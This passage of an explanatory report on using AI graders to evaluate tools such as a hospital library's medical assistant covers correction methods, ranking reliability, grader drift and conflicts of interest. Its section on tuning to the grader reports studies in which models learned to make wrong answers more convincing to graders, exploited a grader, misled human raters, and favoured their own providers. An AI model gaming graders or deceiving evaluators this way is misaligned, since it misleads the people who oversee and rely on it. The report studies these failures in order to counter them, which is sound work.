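The borrowed error rates made a wrong ranking look even more certain, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true gap. The grader's J for Gemma was only 0.09, and Fiedler advises distrusting every estimate when a grader is that poor. Both tested models are small and old, but a hospital could have the same problem if one vendor's writing style suits the grader better than another's.

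Lee and colleagues do identify one case in which old error rates can be reused. If the improved assistant is right 95% of the time and the grader's error rates are unchanged, the assistant's pass rate is 90%. The error-rate correction recovers the 95%, while prediction-powered inference with the old sample subtracts the same 6 points and gives 84%. The error-rate correction still works when the tool is right more or less often, but not when its mistakes become easier or harder for the grader to spot. A new version may well change both, so the validation sample must come from the tool's own outputs, in the field and version that the score describes.

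### How much expert work a grader can save

A general limit helps explain the small gain in the library's example. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) proves that if a grader's marks are correct no more often than the evaluated tool's answers, even unlimited marks from the grader can at most double the value of the expert marks. With 100 expert marks and such a grader, the library would do no better than with 200 expert marks and no grader.

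The proof relies on the correlation ρ between the expert and grader marks. The most that a grader can multiply the value of the expert marks by is:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tool's accuracy. The limit is then 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Roughly, the grader's marks help to the extent that they identify the tool's mistakes, and a grader that is wrong at least as often as the tool will have too many false alarms and misses to do this well.

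The theorem applies to yes-or-no marks, a random sample of expert marks, and corrections that are right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities, which are more informative than yes-or-no marks. Assuming that the grader's error rates are already known could avoid the limit, but that assumption failed for the 60% assistant.

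If the grader is stronger than the tool and makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes, the theorem's limit on label savings rises to a factor of 2/ε, though most graders fall well short of it. The library's grader made 16 mistakes on 100 claims and the assistant made 28, so ε is 0.57 and the limit is 3.5. The grader's actual ρ² is 0.34, which allows only a factor of 1.5.

If the library found a grader with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.95, the grader's 2,000 marks, given the best weight, would make the 100 expert marks worth about 480. But the gain shrinks as the tools being graded improve. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the library's original grader could make 100 expert marks worth at most 119.

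In tests on real data, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models graded much weaker ones, such as Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gains were often far smaller. These models are out of date, but the limit depends on how good the grader is relative to the tool. A niche tool built on a leading model may be about as accurate as the best available grader.

The most practical solution is to make marking easier than answering by giving the grader an answer key or the relevant passage of a drug label. An hour the specialists spend writing answer keys may therefore save more work than an hour spent marking claims, especially if the library will reuse the questions.

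### More flexible corrections

A single pair of error rates hides differences in the grader's accuracy between kinds of claim. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that builds the grader's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate of accuracy. The paper also offers a stratified version, which allows for a grader that is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.

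The library can get some of this benefit with simple arithmetic. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 claims concern recent findings, where the grader is weakest. A random validation sample of 100 would include only about ten of them. The library could instead have the specialists mark 30 recent claims and 70 others, correct the grader's score for each group separately, and weight the results by each group's share of the 2,000 claims. If the corrected scores were 50% for recent claims and 77% for the others, the overall estimate would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 77, or about 74%. The library would also learn that the assistant is much weaker on recent findings.

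For marks on a scale, such as clarity from 1 to 10, sensitivity and specificity don't apply. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, propose a regression that estimates the quality of the tools and the biases of the graders together. In simplified form:

Expected mark = average + grader's leniency + tool's quality + grader's bias towards that tool + effect of length

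A Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each term. If the specialists and two AI graders have all marked answers from two assistants, the library can see whether a grader marks both assistants too harshly or only one. The statistical model can also treat the specialists and AI graders as two groups, which helps when each specialist has marked only a few answers.

The regression can explain why graders disagree, while an ordinary agreement score measures only how much. In one example, human and AI graders appeared to agree less than they would by chance. Most of the disagreement came from the humans' consistently higher marks, and agreement rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed that difference. A consistent difference is much easier to correct than random disagreement. All their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how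 common such biases are. The regression also needs expert marks, because with AI graders alone it could measure their leniency only against one another and would miss any bias they all shared.

For yes-or-no marks, the simpler corrections are probably enough. In a 2026 comparison that Fiedler summarises, Yiqun Chen and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference with the best weight uses the data more efficiently than the error-rate correction, especially when the grader is poor.

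### Ranking tools without knowing their accuracy

A hospital choosing between two assistants may care less about their exact accuracy than about which is better. This can be an easier question. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both tools, the formula for the pass rate gives:

Gap in pass rates = J × gap in true accuracy

As long as J is above zero, the better tool gets the higher pass rate, although the gap in pass rates is smaller than the gap in accuracy. The library's grader would overstate both tools' accuracy, giving 78% to a tool that is right 72% of the time and 83% to one that is right 82% of the time.

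In *Judging the Judges*, a large study from search engine research, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of AI-made labels from eight teams and the organisers' own baselines. Each set rated how relevant passages were to 25 search queries, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these sets with human labels for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs, then used each set to rank search systems from an earlier competition.

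The individual labels agreed poorly with the human ones, with kappas from 0.06 to 0.29, but the resulting rankings of the systems were close to the human ranking. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. Even the set with the lowest kappa had a tau of 0.87, so it ordered about 93% of the pairs as the human labels did. Many random errors cancel out over thousands of labels, and a consistently generous labeller raises every system's score.

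The absolute scores were much less reliable. Human labels averaged 0.90, while the averages of the AI-made sets ranged from 0.31 to 1.46. The set with the highest average was excellent for ranking, with one of the highest taus (0.95), but it greatly overstated how relevant the results were.

Rankings become unreliable when the grader's error rates differ between tools. Suppose the assistant that is right 72% of the time writes so fluently that the grader catches only 40% of its false claims, instead of 61%. Its pass rate rises from 78% to 84%, slightly above that of the assistant that is right 82% of the time. Dorner and colleagues calculate the worst case. If the library knows only that the grader agrees with experts on 84% of each tool's claims, it can be sure of the order only when the tools' true accuracies differ by more than 32 points.

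A high tau can also come mostly from easy comparisons. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examines a 2024 search competition in which an AI grader called UMBRELA ranked 75 systems. Its tau with the human ranking was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20 systems, which means it reversed the human order for about one in four pairs of those systems. Buyers usually choose among the better tools, where the grader is least reliable. Human assessors covered only 27 queries, though, so some of the disagreement at the top may be noise.

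Clarke and Dietz mainly object that a grader stops being an independent measure once the tools it grades use the same method. Clarke's team had entered a system that chose its results with GPT-4o and a published grading prompt. It ranked 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. Tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where the rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

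The simulation is an extreme case, since every system used exactly the labels that later graded it. Reordering the results also made the systems better by human standards. The same thing could happen with a disease assistant if its vendor had the library's grader check each draft and delete the claims it rejected. Of 72 true and 28 false claims, 67 true and 11 false ones would remain. The assistant's true accuracy would rise from 72% to 86%. But if the grader repeated its earlier verdicts, it would accept every remaining claim and score the assistant at 100%.

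The library should therefore ask vendors whether a model filters their answers and, if so, which one. It can use raw pass rates to drop tools that are far behind, after a quick expert check that the grader isn't unusually harsh on them. It needs a validation sample from each finalist. With 100 expert marks per tool and standard errors of about 0.041, a gap of less than about 11 points between two tools could easily be due to chance. Asking every tool the same questions helps somewhat, because an unusually hard set then affects them all.

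### What to report

A published score should let readers repeat the correction and judge how much to trust it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that asks researchers to state whether a model marked other systems' outputs directly or supplied labels for comparison. This is the difference between using the reference model as a grader and as a baseline. Fiedler's checklist adds the correction method, the source of the error rates, and the kinds of chance that the interval covers. The library's report might contain:

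| Item | The library's entry |
|---|---|
| Role of the model | Grader, marking single claims as true or false |
| Raw result | 1,600 of 2,000 claims accepted (80%) |
| Corrected estimate | 74%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 82% |
| Method | Plain prediction-powered inference, chosen in advance |
| Expert marks | 100 claims from this version of the assistant, 72 of them true |
| Sensitivity | 0.93 (0.85 to 0.97) |
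| Specificity | 0.61 (0.42 to 0.76) |
| Claims the grader left unmarked | 80, marked by the specialists and reported separately |
| Covered by the interval | Chance in which claims the library drew, assuming they are independent |
| Not covered | Mistakes by the specialists, and later changes to the assistant or grader |

Fiedler also wants reports that compare tools to give the difference between the grader's J on each tool, with its own interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both tools. Sharing them may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

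If the grader turns out to be poor, the library should make a weaker claim rather than look for a correction that gives a better number. A fair summary of the table is that between about two-thirds and four-fifths of the assistant's claims are true, but this may not be enough for a decision. If the hospital requires at least 70% accuracy, the estimate of 74% is high enough, but the interval extends below 70%. To raise the bottom of the interval to 70% with the same grader and the same estimate, the specialists would have to mark about 465 claims instead of 100.

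## Publishing scores and keeping them valid

Suppose the library publishes its estimate of 74%, and other hospitals start using it to choose an assistant. A difference of a few points can then decide a sale, so vendors have a reason to improve the score as well as the answers. The risk is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A published score also goes out of date as the assistant, the grader and the medical evidence change.

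### Tuning to the grader

A vendor can raise its score by making more of its claims true or by making its false claims easier for the grader to accept. The second can happen without any intent to cheat. If the vendor tries many small changes and keeps the ones that score best, some of those will raise the score without making the answers more accurate.

In the library's validation sample, 72% of the claims were true and the grader caught 61% of the false ones. Suppose a new version of the assistant makes just as many mistakes, but the grader catches only 30% of them. The assistant's pass rate rises from 78% to 87%. Correcting for the grader's old error rates doesn't help, because it gives an estimate that 88% of the claims are true when the real share is still 72%.

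Zhou (2026, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*) tested an extreme case by training a small Qwen model to give answers to school maths problems that the model itself would accept as correct. On 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The training also raised the share of wrong answers passed by a panel of graders from three model families, from 44% to 55%, even though all three had to accept an answer. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared.

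Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason step by step and started out 84% correct, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was only 9 points. The inflation can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so accurate tools have less room for it. For the library's assistant, it would be at most 28 points. A vendor that sees only an occasional published score also gets much less feedback to tune its tool on than Zhou's model got.

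*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a similar result from Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), in which a system that exploited its grader passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test, while the clean baseline passed 68%. Wahi recommends leaving the final decision to checks that wording can't influence. For the library, these could include code that confirms that a cited paper exists or that a dose matches the drug label.

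Even a vendor that uses a grader in good faith may gain little from it. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had a model repeatedly copy tables from documents and used a grader's scores to choose among the attempts. No selection method did better on both datasets than keeping the first attempt.

Vendors can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't like. The library's score has a standard error of about 4.1 points. If a vendor submitted 27 equally good versions and published only the best result, that result would be about 8 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues want every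 result to stay public, with a limit on private variants. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

### Hidden questions, changing methods and spot checks

Keeping the questions secret stops a vendor from training on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that the public model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out test questions and answers without being shown them during the test. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of four models, but counting every leaked question as wrong cut that to 68.6, the lowest. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. In a separate test, small changes to familiar coding tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 84% to 68%, though the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

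Publishing questions doesn't always lead to leakage. *GIM* (2026) compared results on public and private questions for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97, with no sign that any model did unusually well on the public questions. The library can make the same comparison for each tool it grades.

Questions are harder to keep secret when testing a commercial assistant, because the vendor may log every question the library asks. Since a question may no longer be secret after its first use, the library should write mostly new questions for each round and ask them from an ordinary account.

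Forethought's *Design Sketches* suggests evaluators should sometimes "mix up the evaluation methods" so that developers can't optimise for a fixed set of metrics. Forethought didn't test this. Zhou's results suggest switching to a similar grader would help little, since wrong answers tuned to a Qwen grader also fooled graders from the Llama and Gemma families more often.

Switching graders can also change the scores. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from three providers judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau between a grader's ranking of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A library that changed graders every quarter couldn't tell whether a tool had moved up because it had improved or because the grader had changed.

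Changing the kind of evidence is more promising. Zhou's grader accepted 72% of the tuned wrong answers when it was told to rework the problem as it marked, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, that grader could solve most of the problems, and one that has learned an outdated dose will commit to that dose. The library could use answer keys from new drug labels in one round and flip tests with manufacturers' names in the next. Forethought's suggestion is sound if the methods fail in different ways and one part of the test stays constant, so that the library can compare scores over time.

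Expert spot checks remain necessary because they can reveal tuning that every automatic method misses. In the example above, about 14% of accepted claims were false before the vendor's changes and about 23% afterwards. A check of 100 accepted claims would often reveal the difference. The experts should check each claim against its source rather than rely on how convincing it sounds. Zhou cites earlier research in which training on human approval taught models to mislead the people who graded them.

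### When the tool, the grader or the facts change

If the assistant's pass rate falls between March and September, the assistant may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations by having the current grader regularly re-mark an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Since the answers never change, a lasting change in their marks must come from the grader.

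Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When the marking instructions were made stricter, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Li also tested a common alternative, repeating an ordinary 5% significance test whenever a new mark arrives. This alternative raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. The library should therefore fix its checking dates in advance or use a method designed for continuous monitoring.

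In medicine, the experts' marks on the anchor set can go out of date. If a new trial halves a recommended dose, a grader updated with the trial's results will give marks that differ from the old ones and will appear to have become less accurate. The experts need to review the affected anchors whenever an important guideline changes.

Newer graders aren't always stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals.

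| Change of grader | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and 0.73 on a larger set |

Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 grader calls before replacing a grader. If the new grader no longer separates good work from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the work differently, the evaluator has to re-grade. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, calibration may be enough, though it is rarely perfect. GPT-5.5 changed the pass-or-fail result for 33% of the proposals, and calibration reduced this only to 19%.

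*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found no reliable gain in grading accuracy between successive MiniMax releases. Changing the grader affects rankings more in some studies than in others. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), it moved the absolute scores more than the main ranking, while Han and Kim found rankings that depended heavily on the grader.

A simple re-grading rule for the library would be:

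| Event | What the library does |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new base model, search system or collection | Collects new answers and draws a new validation sample |
| The grader or its instructions change | Has both graders mark the same saved answers before the switch |
| A guideline, drug label or major trial changes | Updates the answer keys and anchors, then re-grades the affected topics |
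| No known change for three months | Re-marks the anchors and has the specialists check 30 new claims |
| Twelve months since the last full grading | Repeats the full grading |

The intervals are a judgement about cost. Checking thirty claims a quarter would reveal only a large change, but a large company can afford much closer monitoring. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people mark about 300 outputs every week, with extra weight on new items. If the grader agrees with the majority of raters less well than individual raters do, its operators re-tune it and keep the old marking rules in case the new ones are worse. The grader never fell below that standard during a large online trial.

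During the overlap period, the library has both graders mark the same 300 claims from the assistant's saved answers. Suppose the old grader accepts 240 and the new one 222.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the assistant | 80% | 74% |
| New version of the assistant | – | 77% |

Changing the grader alone lowered the old version's score by 6 points, from 80% to 74%. A reader who compared the published 80% with the new 77% would think the assistant had become worse. With the same grader for both versions, the score rose from 74% to 77%, although with 300 claims per version, a 3-point gain could easily be chance.

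Suppose the new grader rejected 24 claims the old one accepted, and accepted six the old one rejected. The 95% interval for the grader's effect is then about 2.5 to 9.5 points. The specialists should mark those 30 disputed claims. If 20 of the 24 newly rejected claims are false, the new grader is catching errors the old one missed, and the old score was too high.

The library should re-grade each tool's saved answers rather than subtract 6 points from every old score, because a new grader may be stricter with one tool and more lenient with another, as Gemma was with weak and strong proposals. If the developer withdraws the old grader before the overlap, the library can still check the new one against the experts' marks, but it should label the old and new scores as not comparable. Using a downloadable model as a second grader reduces this risk, because the library can keep its own copy.

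### The regress objection

In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first AI systems shrink instead of compounding when AI judgements support other AI judgements. The library's chain of checks is short, since experts check the grader and the grader checks the assistant. It gets longer if another model writes the answer key, or if the library approves each new grader because it agrees with the last one.

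Suppose experts' labels are correct, and each model in a chain learns to label claims as true or false from the model before it, with an error rate of e per step. Two errors on the same claim cancel out. If the errors are independent, the share of correct labels after k steps is:

Accuracy = (1 + (1 − 2e)^k) / 2

With an error rate of 5% at each step, accuracy is 95% after one step, 80% after five and 67% after ten. Each model agrees with its predecessor on 95% of claims, so no single comparison would look alarming. An error that every model shares doesn't grow this way, but nothing in the chain will reveal it.

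The main reply is that direct checks can catch errors passed down the chain. When specialists mark a random sample of the assistant's latest claims, they measure the combined effect of every earlier error, so the library doesn't need to know how many AI judgements went into training the grader. In Zhou's experiment, a hidden set of correct answers revealed the inflated pass rate even though three graders had missed much of the inflation.

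This reply is convincing, within limits, for claims that somebody can check. With one hundred expert marks, the library's interval was still 16 points wide, so a smaller accumulated error could go unnoticed. The experts can also be wrong. Forethought adds that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive as AI takes over more of the other work, which will tempt evaluators to check less often.

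Some answers can't be checked directly. Forethought's examples include whether a conceptual explanation clarifies something or is merely satisfying, and forecasts about the very distant future. For the disease assistant, an example might be a patient's outlook 20 years after a treatment that is only two years old. The library shouldn't publish an accuracy score for such answers. It can report only whether they are consistent and whether they cite their sources faithfully.

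Forethought hopes that researchers can design self-play training, in which a system improves by working against itself, so that there is good reason to expect it to lead towards the truth. Zhou's training was a form of self-play without such a safeguard, and it made the model's mistakes more convincing. This result doesn't refute Forethought's idea, but it does show how important such a safeguard is.

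### Entrenched trust

People adopt tools they trust, and a widely used tool gains more trust. Forethought calls the bad version of this "trust lock-in", in which an early but mediocre tool keeps its position partly by recommending itself and criticising its rivals. Proxy grading could make this worse if hospitals trust one model as a grader. Tools that resemble the grader may get higher marks through shared errors and self-preference. They may then sell better and make the grader's answers seem even more normal.

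Some models favour their developers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined which company's services models chose when writing software. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google's by 19 percentage points when answering directly and by 39 when working as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned slightly against Google when answering directly, but favoured it by 16 points as an agent. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models respond to news stories about their creators. It gave xAI a score of 0.15, where 1 means entirely favourable responses about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about others. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude and GPT models tilted towards their own companies in a forecast about AI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro tilted slightly against Google. The bias therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

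If the grader rejects a tool's new but correct advice, the vendor could raise the tool's score by removing that advice. The library should therefore let vendors appeal a rejected claim by supplying evidence, and the specialists should decide the appeal.

Appeals bias scores upward, because no vendor will appeal when the grader accepts a false claim. In the validation sample, the grader wrongly rejected five claims and wrongly accepted 11. If the vendor appealed all five rejections and won, its pass rate would rise from 78% to 83%, although only 72% of its claims were true. The library should use successful appeals to improve its answer keys and then re-grade every tool, instead of adding points to one tool's score.

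Accurate scores may not be enough to displace a popular tool. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) describes a future in which evaluations show that one AI system is the most accurate, but few people notice. The system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival becomes skilled at making its own users distrust the more accurate system. This scenario is fiction and supports no prediction, but it suggests that the library should present its evidence in a form that sceptical readers can check. Forethought wants auditable records for the same reason. Once the library has retired a set of questions, it can publish them with the assistant's answers and marks.

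### Who should run the grading

A developer has a conflict of interest when its model grades competitors, and removing names from the answers doesn't eliminate it, because the developer may also choose the questions, define the quality being measured and decide whether to publish. In its test of political bias, Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude and its competitors on even-handedness, which it also trains Claude to show. A company can do well on such a test even with an unbiased grader, because it trained its model to meet the same definition. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI had reported from its own testing that GPT-5 was less politically biased than its previous models.

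Evaluators can also influence the result through technical settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions, depending on the configuration. Another model scored about 80% through some hosting companies and less than 40% through others. The article also says that OpenAI secretly funded the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

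Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), six large AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but each will hire its own. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many independent assessors are small organisations that may depend financially on the companies they assess. A government body can avoid that dependence but still face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

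An evaluator's independence is also of limited use without access to private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. For a niche tool, the most useful private fact is probably which base model it uses, and the vendor could tell an evaluator this in confidence.

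A group of hospital libraries may be the best choice for the disease assistant. Its members bear some of the consequences of wrong answers and don't sell a competing product. They can also share the expert work. Raising the bottom of the library's interval to 70% would take roughly 465 marks, or about 47 for each of ten hospitals. Members may still want to defend subscriptions they have already bought, so the group should publish its data and let others repeat the grading. Forethought has argued for several verifying institutions with different political affiliations, so that more people can find one they trust. Groups with different funders would serve the same purpose here.

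### What a published score should disclose

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making web pages more prominent in AI answers, recommends that researchers who use AI graders report sensitivity, specificity and patterns of disagreement, and keep at least one measure that doesn't depend on a grader. For a score that buyers will use, the library should add the facts that reveal tuning, ageing and conflicts of interest. Its entry might read:

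| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tool | Product name, version if known, and the dates on which the library collected the answers |
| Grader | Exact model version, marking instructions, settings and documents supplied |
| Questions | 400 from the library's own reference desk, unseen by the vendor before the test, with publication planned after their retirement |
| Validation sample and error rates | The expert-marked claims, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals |
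| Base-model kinship | The assistant's base model and its relation to the grader, or "vendor declined to say" |
| Attempts | Every version graded, including those with worse results |
| Measure without a grader | Share of cited papers that exist |
| Interests | Who paid, who supplied the grader, and any ties between the specialists and the vendors |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after grading, or earlier if the assistant, the grader or a major guideline changes |

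"Vendor declined to say" is useful information, because it warns readers that the grader and the assistant may share a base model.

An expired score should stay on the page with its date and the reason it expired. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had silently removed 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of removals included only 47. If the library deleted old entries the same way, a vendor's bad result could disappear as soon as the vendor released a new version.
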